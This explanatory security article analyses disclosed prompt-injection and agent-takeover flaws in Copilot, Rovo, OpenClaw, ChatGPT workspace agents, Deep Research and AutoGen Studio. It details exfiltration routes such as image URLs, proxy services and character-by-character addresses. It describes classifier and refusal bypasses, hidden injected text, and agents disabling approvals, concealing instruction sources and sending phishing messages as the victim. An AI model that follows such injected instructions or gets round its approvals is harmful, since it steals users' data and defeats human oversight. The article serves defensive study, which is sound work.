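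Microsoft may have changed Copilot's behaviour between the two pieces of research. Copilot's responses about disabled features fit this, but Microsoft had not yet released its January fix when Varonis reported CoSnitch. Alternatively, Varonis may have described the parameter as it stood in August 2026, when it published the later report. Neither report mentions the difference, which determines whether a link with only the ordinary parameter is a one-click attack or needs a second action from the victim.

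CoSnitch could reach more than Reprompt because it used connectors, which let Copilot use permissions the user granted earlier for services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Copilot can use these permissions whenever a conversation requires them, and was designed on the assumption that the user started the conversation. An auto-run link lets an attacker start one with the same permissions.

The researchers extracted the data using Copilot's ability to fetch and summarise web pages. They had Copilot put what it found into a URL on their server and then summarise the page at that URL. They also had it encode the data, partly so that password filters would not recognise any passwords in it.

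In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, reports that Varonis also extracted calendar details, the names of files in Drive and saved chat history. Varonis described another flaw, in Copilot's persistent memory, that an attacker could exploit through a web page the user asked Copilot to summarise.

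The CoSnitch flaw was in the consumer product, though Varonis presents it as a danger to businesses. An attacker could get company data only from someone who had connected a work account to their personal assistant or discussed work in it.

Microsoft published its record, CVE-2026-24301, on 18 August 2026. It credits three finders, including one who works at Varonis and one at Microsoft. It rates the flaw Critical, with a CVSS base score of 8.8, the highest possible for a flaw that needs a user action and has no change of scope. The score reflects a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, although Microsoft titled the record as information disclosure. The ability to alter Copilot's memory could justify the integrity rating. The availability rating is harder to justify, and Microsoft gives no reason for it.

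CoSnitch, a consumer flaw, scored 8.8, while SearchLeak, which exposed company mailboxes, scored 6.5. CoSnitch would also have scored 6.5 if Microsoft had counted only its effect on confidentiality.

### RovoBlast: one link for any organisation

Rovo answers questions and runs agents across Atlassian's products, including the task tracker Jira and Confluence, which holds shared documents. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that Rovo had its own link parameter for putting a prompt into the chat, and that the prompt ran when a signed-in user opened the link. Rovo did not warn the user, ask for confirmation or mark the conversation as started from a link.

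Rovo's address normally contains an identifier for the organisation, but if the attacker left it blank, Atlassian would send the user to their own default organisation. An attacker could therefore send the same link to employees of many companies without knowing where each person worked.

A researcher known as loacker submitted the flaw through Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes for software makers. According to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026 it accepted the report at priority P2, the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five levels, and paid $6,000. It deployed the fix on 8 July, about eight months after the report.

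In the demonstration, Rovo found a Confluence page containing a private API key, a secret that lets one program use another. The prompt then had Rovo request an image from the researcher's server using an address that contained the key, which sent the key to that server. loacker also demonstrated the technique on data from Jira and from two connected Microsoft services, SharePoint and Outlook.

Varonis later described a more capable way to extract data. Rovo includes a research agent that can browse arbitrary websites over several steps by itself. An attacker could use it to collect internal material, rework it and send it to an outside site in a single run. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, notes that this reduced the number of steps that involved the user.

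The accounts differ on how strong Rovo's guardrails were. loacker's submission used indirect wording to get around the model's refusals, and its example also asked Rovo to do everything twice, as in Reprompt. Varonis later called the guardrails "almost non-existent" and found the repetition unnecessary. The researchers probably started with what had worked on Copilot and then found Rovo's guardrails easier to bypass.

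The Hacker News (2026) found no CVE number for RovoBlast as of 8 August, so it has no CVSS score from Atlassian or the NVD. Bugcrowd's P2 rating measures how urgently a vendor should deal with a report, and it can't be converted into a score comparable with Microsoft's.

### What a click could expose

Copilot Personal and Rovo accepted nearly the same kind of link, so the harm differed mostly because the assistants could read different data. The table separates what the researchers extracted, or described a server requesting, from what else the assistant's permissions would have allowed.

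| Attack | Data in the researchers' examples | Other data in reach | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometJacking (Comet) | Summaries of email, calendar and contact data | Other material in the assistant's memory | A request to the attacker's server |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Time, location, facts about the user, summary of the last chat | Recently opened files and other account data | Copilot's web fetch |
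| SearchLeak (Copilot Enterprise Search) | Title of an email | Email text, meetings, SharePoint and OneDrive files | An image request through Bing |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Full email text, calendar details, Drive file names, chat history | Outlook and OneDrive, if connected | Copilot's web fetch |
| RovoBlast (Rovo) | An API key in Confluence; data from Jira, SharePoint and Outlook | Any of more than 50 kinds of service, if connected | An image fetch or the research agent |

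Reprompt probably exposed the largest share of its product's users, because it worked on anyone signed in to Copilot Personal. CoSnitch was worse than Reprompt for users who had connected Gmail, but not much worse for users with no connectors. The two workplace products had access to valuable data without employees having to opt in. Copilot Enterprise Search exists to search company mail and files, and Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans.

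The figure of more than 50 services is the number of platforms that a company can connect to Rovo, and few companies would connect them all. Varonis also asked Rovo to list the sources it could read, which has the same weakness as asking Copilot about its parameters. The API key and the connected Microsoft services are better evidence because loacker extracted data from them.

In every case, the attacker got only what the victim could already open. The Hacker News notes this limit for Rovo but says it shouldn't be much comfort, because companies buy such assistants to give each account a wide view. A junior employee with access to an old Confluence page full of passwords may never find it, but Rovo can search for it in seconds.

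### What the repairs changed

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and CoSnitch on its own servers, and Atlassian did the same for RovoBlast, so customers had nothing to install. Malwarebytes reported that Microsoft fixed Reprompt in its monthly security update for January 2026. Neither company has published much about what it changed. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*) that the company had rolled out protections for "the scenario described" in Reprompt and was working on more measures against similar techniques. In its records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Microsoft says only that it has fully mitigated the flaws.

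The later findings suggest that Microsoft fixed the reported routes one at a time. It fixed Reprompt in January, but an auto-run link still worked in Copilot Enterprise Search until Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, a fix it announced in June. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch in Copilot Personal in August. Kantra calls this the final fix, so Microsoft may have made partial fixes earlier.

The Next Web overstates the case when it says each disclosure bypassed protections that the previous fix should have established. Reprompt and SearchLeak were in different products, and Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft released its Reprompt fix. The sequence shows that Microsoft did not remove auto-run from all its assistants after the first report, but it gives less evidence about whether the Reprompt fix itself was weak.

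Varonis published the Reprompt method for Copilot in January 2026, but Rovo remained vulnerable to a very similar link until July. A reader of the Copilot report could have tried the same idea on Rovo during those months. Neither Varonis nor loacker reported any real attack on Rovo, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch.

Atlassian's fix is the only one with a published effect on the link itself. According to loacker, who checked it, crafted links no longer insert an attacker's instructions into Rovo and run them. One-click prompt links work because a product runs text that the user did not choose to send, and the fix removes that cause. A vendor can do this completely by changing only how its own page handles an address.

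The model acts on instructions wherever they come from, and the vendor can't remove this deeper cause as easily. Another security firm, PromptArmor, demonstrated the problem with Rovo in a report of 5 August 2026. It hid instructions in a document, which a user uploaded while asking Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collected ticket and page contents and sent them out by opening an address on the attacker's server. PromptArmor had told Atlassian about the problem in May, and its report, published almost a month after Atlassian fixed the link flaw, still described Rovo as vulnerable.

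According to The Hacker News, PromptArmor attributes the problem to the lack of any check on whether Rovo assembled the address it is about to open. Turning off Rovo's web search did not help, because Rovo opens addresses with a separate tool. No one else has confirmed that last result, but it agrees with Taler's finding in SearchLeak, where the assistant could not reach the internet and the data left through the browser and Bing.

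Varonis concludes from this that cutting off an agent's own internet access is not enough to avoid Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The last condition can still hold because the agent's answer appears in a browser, which has internet access too.

A rule against opening addresses that the assistant built from private data would have stopped the fetches in Reprompt and CoSnitch, since both put stolen text in the address. To stop SearchLeak, the vendor would also have had to apply the rule to images in the answer. An attacker could still get around the rule with ready-made addresses. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT in which the attacker supplied one address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could then spell out a secret one character at a time by opening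 the matching addresses in order, without changing any of them.

Varonis mostly recommends that customers limit what the assistant can access by disconnecting unused services and excluding legal, financial and personnel records. This helps against every attack in the table and against undiscovered ones, but it makes the assistant less useful.

Varonis gives weaker advice to users, suggesting that they read a pre-filled prompt before running it. This is sensible for products that wait for the user to submit the prompt, but in CoSnitch the prompt ran when the page loaded, so the user had no chance to read it first.

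Atlassian's customers can also switch Rovo off, at least in part. Varonis and Mascellino say that companies cannot fully remove it, but The Hacker News says that administrators can block its features for supported apps. However, on a site with several products from the Jira family, Rovo's chat and search stay available until administrators block Rovo in all of those products.

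## Links and pages that give an attacker control of an agent

A prompt link works only if the model acts on the text in it, so Varonis and loacker had to word their requests with some care. Other links give the attacker the credential used to command an agent, or the power to set its rules. These attacks require little or no persuasion of the model, so making it better at resisting injected instructions would not stop them.

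Researchers disclosed two flaws of this kind in 2026. A link to the open-source agent OpenClaw gave the attacker the credential. A link to ChatGPT's agent builder created a new agent that followed the attacker's instructions. The second link also counts as a prompt link because it carried a prompt that ran automatically.

### How OpenClaw's control page gave away its token

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can read the owner's messages and run commands on the computer. A background program called the gateway directs the agent, and the owner manages the gateway through a control page in a browser. According to the project's documentation, *Control UI*, the owner can use this page to manage the configuration, the scheduled jobs and the rules on which commands need approval.

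The control page proves to the gateway that it is acting for the owner by presenting a token, a secret string that the browser kept in its storage. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how a link could extract the token:

1. The control page read a gateway address from the link and saved it, replacing the real one.
2. The page connected to that address as soon as it loaded.
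3. The page sent the stored token as part of connecting.

If the link named the attacker's server, the attacker received the token. The security firm depthfirst notes that each operation is safe in isolation. An owner whose gateway runs on another machine needs a way to enter its address, and the page has to send the token to sign in. But the page sent a token meant for one gateway to whichever address the link supplied, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

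The victim must have already signed in to the control page, so that the browser had a token to steal. After that, the victim only had to click the link once, or visit a page that forwarded the browser to it, without typing or approving anything.

A second firm, Ethiack, found the flaw independently. According to Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026), the company ran its AI testing agent against a running copy of OpenClaw on 26 January. The agent analysed the control page's code, found that a link could replace the gateway address, and confirmed the theft of the token after about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack reported the flaw the same day, and the maintainers fixed the main version of the code on 28 January. They released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious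 Link* (2026).

Both firms sell automated security testing, so their accounts are partly advertisements. But their descriptions of the flaw match each other and the maintainers' advisory, so the mechanism isn't in doubt.

### Reaching an agent that listens only on the user's machine

A stolen token should be useless against most OpenClaw installations because their owners set the gateway to listen only on the loopback address, which is reachable only from the same computer. An attacker elsewhere on the internet cannot connect to the gateway directly, even with a valid token.

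The attacker gets around this by using the victim's browser, which runs on the same machine as the gateway. The control page leaks the token through an ordinary outgoing connection to the attacker's server. A script on the attacker's page, running in the victim's browser, then connects to the local gateway with the stolen token and passes along the attacker's commands.

The same-origin policy would normally restrict the script, but browsers don't apply it to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions. The browser tells the server which site opened the connection, and the server decides whether to accept it. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check the site, so it accepted connections from anywhere on the web.

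The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), attributes the exposure of loopback installations to the victim's browser starting the outgoing connection. That explains how the token reaches the attacker but not how the attacker then reaches the gateway, so depthfirst's account is more complete. If the gateway had checked the origin of WebSocket connections, the stolen token would have been dangerous mainly to owners who had exposed their gateway to the internet.

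OpenClaw uses the same local address and port by default on every computer, so the attacker could try the attack on every visitor to a single malicious page without knowing anything about their setup.

Chrome now makes this kind of attack harder by asking users for permission before a public website connects to a local address. Visualware, a software maker whose browser-based tests rely on local connections, explains that the prompt has covered ordinary requests since October 2025 but WebSockets only since version 147, in April 2026. OpenClaw's flaw became known between those dates, and its gateway used WebSockets, which Chrome still allowed without asking. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the Chrome project's notice of the change, explains that local WebSocket connections are open to many of the same attacks as ordinary local requests. In the discussion below the notice, a Chrome developer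 adds that the team had delayed the change several times after talking to people who use WebSockets.

Chrome's permission prompt appears when a public site contacts a local address, but not when a local page sends the token to a public server. It therefore would not protect an owner whose unpatched gateway is exposed on the internet. Firefox and Safari had no equivalent restriction when Visualware wrote its page.

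### From a stolen token to commands on the machine

Reprompt and SearchLeak could take only data that the assistant could read. The OpenClaw token was more useful to an attacker because it carried administrator rights over the gateway, including the right to change how the agent asks for approval.

OpenClaw asks the owner by default before it runs a dangerous command. An owner can also make the agent run its commands in a container, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. depthfirst's researcher used the stolen token to turn off the approval requests, move command execution out of the container and onto the computer itself, and then tell the gateway to run a command. He didn't have to find a weakness in either protection. The language model took no part in this, so its training to refuse harmful requests couldn't stop the attack.

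Control of an agent includes control of its safety settings, unless something outside the agent enforces them.

In Branquinho's version, once the attacker's script had connected to the gateway, it instead sent the agent a message asking it to run commands. This does involve the model, but the request arrives through the owner's channel with the owner's credential, so to the model it looks like an ordinary instruction from the owner.

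Security researchers call the result remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer. Besides using the accounts connected to the agent, the attacker can read, change or delete any file that the gateway's account on the computer can reach, including other programs' passwords and keys. They can also install software that keeps running after the victim closes the browser.

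MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, with user interaction required and a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA's entry in the same record lists a working demonstration of the attack and rates it "not automatable". It rates the technical impact as total, whereas SearchLeak's was partial.

Taking over a computer is worse than reading someone's connected email, but CoSnitch got the same score because both flaws had reached the cap for attacks that need a click. A scorer who regarded the container and the computer around it as separate security authorities could argue for a change of scope, which would raise the score to 9.6 under FIRST's formula. That argument applies only to owners who had turned the container on.

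### The repair, and later flaws of the same kind

After the repair, the control page asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. Every later step of the attack required the stolen token, so this confirmation stops the whole attack. Owners whose gateway runs on another machine can still use a link to set its address.

A confirmation like this is easier to judge than most other confirmations. Most owners rarely or never move their gateway, so a request to switch is suspicious even to someone who can't tell a good address from a bad one. But an owner who approves it out of habit still loses the token.

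depthfirst and the advisory both describe the repair as the added confirmation, and neither mentions a check on where WebSocket connections come from. Installing the new version also doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked. depthfirst therefore advises owners who suspect a leak to replace their tokens as well.

In later versions, according to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, the control page keeps the token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address, instead of in the browser's persistent storage as before. This addresses the cause more directly than a confirmation does, because a token that belongs to one address shouldn't be sent to another, even if the owner approves.

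In a later, related flaw, the project's macOS app put the gateway's token and password in the control page's URL, and the page then saved the token in persistent storage. GitLab notes that this put reusable administrator credentials where scripts could read them. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.7.

Two other flaws also involve an address that the owner did not choose. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), published in February, describes a flaw in which one of the agent's own tool calls could supply the gateway address, which could make the owner's computer try to connect to servers someone else chose. The flaw scored 7.6 and needed no click, but the attacker needed some existing privileges. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), from July, describes a feature that could send the gateway's credentials to a model-supplied address on the same machine.

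The July flaw matters less in practice, because an attacker would need something already listening on the victim's computer to receive the credentials. But the attack involves the model again, so an attacker who can influence the model's output through a poisoned message could try to influence the address too. A confirmation on the control page does not prevent this, but a rule that the gateway sends credentials only to addresses the owner has configured would cover links, tools and model output.

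### A ChatGPT link that built an agent

Employees can build OpenAI's workspace agents inside their company's ChatGPT account. The agents can use Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams, and can run on a schedule. Normally, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an employee tells the builder what the agent should do, reviews and adjusts a draft plan, and then creates the agent.

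Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found that a link could complete this process without the employee. The link opened the builder with a template already selected and instructions that the builder carried out as soon as the page loaded. The researchers called the attack AgentForger.

The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents, have previously authorised at least one connector, and click the link. ChatGPT showed no new consent screen because the victim had already consented to the connectors.

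In the demonstration, the builder did the following after the click:

- It created an agent from the template and attached the victim's existing connectors.
- It changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask", the default for actions such as sending mail, to "Never ask".
- It published the agent and set up several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes.
- It started the agent immediately in preview mode, which is meant for testing but acts on the real accounts.

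This link gave instructions to the agent builder, which sets what an agent can access and when it has to ask for permission, whereas other auto-run links gave an assistant a task to do in the current conversation. The researchers' instructions were an undisguised list of steps, and the builder followed them because it is designed to configure agents.

Zenity Labs identifies two causes. The builder treated text from a link as a command, and that text could switch off the approvals meant to restrain an agent. OpenAI's published fix deals with the link. If users can still change approvals by telling the builder what they want, an employee who pasted in a stranger's instructions could end up with a similar agent, though they could read the instructions first.

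Every five minutes, the forged agent checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. According to a second report by Zenity Labs, the agent mapped the company's people, roles and projects. It found a term sheet for an acquisition, a board presentation with planned job cuts, and a file of employees' pay. It also found passwords in Slack messages and sent colleagues a Teams message, under the victim's name, with a link to a fake Microsoft login page.

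The researchers presented the search for passwords as a graded exercise for a tool that detects leaks. They don't explain why, but they may have expected the model to refuse a plain request, or found that it did. Controlling an agent's settings doesn't remove all of the model's trained refusals, so an attacker may still need to persuade the model.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. According to Zenity's 23 July announcement, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI removed the link parameter that made the attack possible. Atlassian took about eight months to fix a similar parameter in Rovo.

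Zenity also claims that every organisation using workspace agents with authorised connectors was exposed. That is fair for organisations but overstates how many employees were at risk, because the feature was off by default for Enterprise customers at launch and administrators can limit which employees may build agents. In another post, Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. This would be more reassuring if it came from OpenAI, which has records of which agents its customers created and how.

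### What one click gives the attacker

| | OpenClaw | ChatGPT agent builder |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | The gateway's token, with administrator rights | An agent that follows the attacker's emails |
| What it can reach | The computer's files and programs, and the agent's accounts | Mail, chat, files and calendars that the victim had connected |
| How long it lasts | Until the owner replaces the token, or longer if the attacker installs something | Until someone deletes the agent or cuts off its access |
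| Who can revoke it | The owner | The victim or a workspace administrator |

The ChatGPT attacker controls an agent that uses the victim's credentials, but doesn't hold the credentials. Deleting the agent therefore ends the attacker's access, except through any passwords the agent has already sent out. OpenAI's removal of the link parameter wouldn't delete an agent that an attacker had already created, so a customer attacked before 8 June would still have to find and delete it.

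With OpenClaw, the attacker has the token itself. If the gateway is exposed to the internet, they can sign in from anywhere until the owner replaces the token. If it listens only locally, they stay connected only while the victim keeps the malicious page open, but depthfirst says the whole attack takes milliseconds. An attacker who used that time to install software would keep their access after the page closed and the owner changed the token, and the owner would then have to clean or rebuild the computer.

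Usually only OpenClaw's owner is in a position to notice an attack. The project's documentation describes a command for revoking a browser's access, and a browser on a new device usually needs a one-time approval before it can connect. But the gateway automatically approves direct connections from a browser on the same computer, where the attacker's script runs, so the owner couldn't count on an unexpected approval request as a warning.

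In companies that use ChatGPT, administrators provide a second defence. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that they can delete any agent and export logs of every change to an agent and every run. OpenAI aims for 99% of events to appear in those logs within 30 minutes. An agent that runs every five minutes could therefore run about six times before an administrator had any chance of seeing it, and the logs would make it look as if an employee had built the agent for themselves.

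According to OpenAI, administrators can restrict in advance the values that agents may use in an app's actions across the whole workspace. This control is separate from the approval settings in the builder. If a company had allowed agents to send mail only to its own domain, the forged agent couldn't have emailed its findings to the attacker, even with approvals set to "Never ask". The attacker would have needed another way to get the findings out, such as a calendar invitation with an outside guest, which Zenity Labs also tested.

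## Attacks in which the user opens nothing from the attacker

Zenity Labs needed one click to forge an agent in ChatGPT. The agent then checked the victim's inbox every five minutes and followed instructions in the attacker's emails without the victim opening them. Many ordinary assistants also read incoming material for their users, so an attacker who can get text into that material may not need a click.

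### How retrieval replaces the click

A language model has no information about a company's contracts or last week's meetings unless software puts it in the model's input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the assistant searches the sources it can reach, adds what it finds to the question, and has the model answer from the combined text.

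Outsiders can write to many of those sources, not only to email and public web pages. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security firm Radware on a flaw in ChatGPT, lists other routes for an attack, including calendar invitations, shared files, chat messages, customer records and the description files of code projects. The user doesn't have to open any of these, because the assistant reads the stored copy. An attacker can also hide the text from anyone who does open it, for example by using white letters on a white background.

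### EchoLeak, from an email to an image request

Aim Security built a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the vulnerability's CVSS score as 9.3 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

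The attacker in this case is outside the company and can't use its Copilot, but can email an employee who does. Microsoft's classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions. Aim's researchers got past it by writing the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader. They also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so that its answer wouldn't reveal where the instructions came from.

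Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents. This put the attacker's text and the company's data in the same input. Following the email's instructions, the model put the most sensitive information from that input in a web address and included the address in its answer.

Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple markup language, but missed a variant that puts the address in a separate place from the link text. A link would have made EchoLeak a one-click attack, because the employee would have had to click it. The researchers used an image instead, which the chat window requests as soon as it displays the answer.

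Microsoft's content security policy would still have stopped the browser from loading an image from an unknown server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of outside addresses. The researchers routed the image through that service, which contacted their server and passed on the data in the address.

SearchLeak used almost the same indirect route a year later, through Bing instead of Teams. Microsoft had fixed the reported flaw, but Bing was also on the approved list and could fetch any address an outsider gave it.

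The employee had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, but didn't have to open the email, click anything or approve anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack did not rely on specific user behaviour, which is fair because many everyday questions would do. Whether the attack is "zero-click" depends on which user actions one counts.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a production AI system. Willison (2025) instead describes it as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which stolen data leaves through a link. Willison's description better explains how the attack works. The main achievement of the researchers who developed it was getting a familiar technique past three of Microsoft's safeguards in turn.

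### A shared document and a research task

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Copilot Studio and Salesforce Einstein among the targets. In the Salesforce demonstration, crafted entries in a customer database redirected customer contacts to the attacker's domains. In another demonstration, a doctored Jira ticket caused the coding tool Cursor to leak API keys.

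The ChatGPT demonstration used a Google document with the attacker's text in tiny white letters. If someone shared the document with a user, it appeared in the user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT could search through a connector. In The Decoder's example, the user then asked for a summary of a meeting, but ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for API keys and sent them to an outside server as part of a web address.

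Zenity Labs (2025) announced that these attacks required no user action, but the ChatGPT version needed the user to make that ordinary request. OpenAI quickly fixed the specific flaw. The method could carry only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but an API key is short and may give access to much more.

Radware's ShadowLeak, an email attack, worked on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before it writes a report. A user can let it read Gmail and search the web in the same task. Radware sent the victim an email that instructed Deep Research to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a website. The email presented the site as an official company service, but it belonged to the researchers.

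The attack then depended on the user starting a suitable task. In Radware's example, the user asked the agent to research that day's emails and check every source about a new employee. This favoured the attacker, because such a broad request almost guarantees that the agent will read the planted email. A request about holiday bookings might never have triggered the attack.

In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's browser displayed an answer. In ShadowLeak, it left from OpenAI's own servers when Deep Research opened a web page, so a company's network monitoring could not inspect the request and the user saw no broken image or odd link. Radware also found that OpenAI limited the sites from which ChatGPT's answers could load images but placed no comparable limit on the addresses the research agent could open.

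Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

That same month, Radware's Zvika Babo reported another set of flaws, ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, it could take data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. ZombieAgent sent secrets out one character at a time through ready-made web addresses. The theft again ran entirely in OpenAI's cloud, according to Radware's announcement, reprinted in KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* also lists a one-click version, one that persisted through ChatGPT's memory and one that could spread like a worm. OpenAI fixed the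 flaws in mid-December.

### Agents that start without a user

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the ChatGPT part of AgentFlayer worked only after someone asked a question. An agent can also start without one, either on a schedule or when something arrives, such as an email, a support ticket or a job application.

An attacker can choose when to attack an agent that processes every message, and can try again with each new email. With an assistant that answers questions, an attacker whose email fails may wait days for another suitable question.

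Unattended agents are harder to steal data from in one respect. An image request like EchoLeak's works only if a browser displays the answer, which may not happen when an agent files tickets overnight. The attacker then needs the agent to have a tool that can send data out, such as email or web browsing. The forged ChatGPT agent could send email without asking because the attacker had turned off its approvals. With the default setting, it would have waited for a person's approval before sending its first email.

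Some attacks on unattended agents need no way out, as with the CV that tells a screening tool to approve its author.

### AutoJack: the agent visits the page

In June, Microsoft (2026) described a different route, which its researchers called AutoJack. It involved AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. Developers run AutoGen Studio on their own machines, often alongside an agent that can browse the web. Part of the program could start helper programs that give agents extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

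That part trusted connections that appeared to come from the same machine, skipped the login check even if the developer had turned logins on for everything else, and ran whatever command the connection's address contained. If the agent opened the attacker's page, a script on the page could connect to AutoGen Studio and run a program under the developer's account.

This resembles the attack on OpenClaw, in which a script in the owner's browser connected to the local gateway. In AutoJack, the agent's browser makes the connection, so the developer never has to see the page. The attack works once the agent opens the page, even if the model doesn't follow any text on it. Microsoft notes that its detector for injected instructions might catch text that steers an agent towards the page, but wouldn't stop the script that runs there.

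Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. A browser normally reports which site a script came from, so the check should have rejected a script from the attacker's site even inside the agent's browser. Microsoft says the check accepted the script because that browser ran on the same machine. Its demonstration was local, which might explain the result. The attack as a whole depends on this point, though the other two weaknesses don't.

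In the demonstration, a user typed the attacker's address into a page-summarising app, so it was a one-click attack. Microsoft also describes a version in which the attacker leaves a comment on a genuine news site and the agent gets from there to the malicious page. The user would not have to enter the attacker's address in that version.

The flaw affected only the few developers who had built the program from its main source code before the fix, because the flawed code never appeared in a published package. The fix removed commands from the address and put the connection behind the normal login check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft expects other frameworks to have the same combination of a powerful local service that trusts anything on its machine and an agent on that machine that opens untrusted pages.

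| Case | How the attacker's content arrives | What starts the attack | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | A question that makes Copilot retrieve the email | The user's browser requests an image through Teams |
| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT) | Shared document | An ordinary request to ChatGPT | ChatGPT sends API keys in a web address |
| ShadowLeak | Email | A research task that covers mail and the web | OpenAI's servers open the attacker's address |
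| Event-triggered agent | Email, ticket or application | The arrival of the item | The agent uses whichever tools it has |
| AutoJack | Web page | An agent's visit to the page | A program runs on the developer's machine |

### Why zero-click doesn't mean certain

A zero-click attack can still fail at several points. The email has to get past the spam filter, the assistant has to retrieve it, the model has to follow its instructions, and the system has to let data out. There also has to be data worth stealing. Radware's test assumed that the inbox already held a real message with the employee's details.

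Radware's account shows that the later steps can take a lot of work. Asking the agent to send the data to an outside address failed, even when the request presented the transfer as something the user wanted. The agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then questioned the agent and read the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to learn which tool the agent used to open pages. Naming the tool in the email worked some of the time, and telling the agent to keep trying worked more often, but the agent sometimes left out the personal data. The researchers solved this last problem by having the agent encode the data first, on the pretext of protecting it.

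After that, Radware reports success in 100% of repeated tests, without saying how many there were. The agent was sure to read the email in these tests, so the figure measures how often the attack worked against the model and its restrictions once the email was read. A real campaign would succeed less often, because the agent might not retrieve the email.

Nobody has published the numbers needed to say how much worse these attacks are. As an illustration, suppose an email has a 20% chance of entering an assistant's input, the model follows it half the time, and the data gets out in 90% of those cases. One email then works 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it to 30 employees has a 1 − 0.91³⁰ = 94% chance of succeeding at least once. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a filter that recognises the email would probably block every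 copy. Even so, a low success rate per email doesn't mean a large company is safe.

An attacker can also test unsuccessful versions on their own account before targeting anyone, much as Radware went through failed versions before it had a reliable one. David C suggests that defenders may notice failed tool calls. If the failures happened during testing, noticing them would help OpenAI, which runs the servers, more than the victim's employer.

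### Limits on outbound requests

The useful defences against these attacks restrict what the assistant reads, what it can access and where it can send data. They work equally well against one-click attacks.

Data theft of this kind stops if any part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" is missing, and removing the ability to send data out often sacrifices the least functionality. A workplace chat window can do its job while loading images from very few places. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got through Microsoft's limits because the list of approved sites included services that fetch other addresses. With a stricter list, Copilot's users would have lost some link previews or image searches at most.

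Deep Research couldn't do open-ended research under the same limit, because it could open only approved sites. A vendor could instead let the agent browse freely until it has read private data and then block further requests. This would have stopped ShadowLeak as Radware built it, but it would also keep the agent from going online to look up something it had found in the user's mail.

Outbound limits don't prevent harm inside the company's systems. In the Salesforce demonstration, the assistant changed customer records, which it had permission to edit.

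### Keeping untrusted content apart

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from the user's question and internal documents. A developer can label external text and tell the model never to follow instructions inside the labels. This is easy to do, but Ye and colleagues' findings on role tags give little reason to expect the model to comply.

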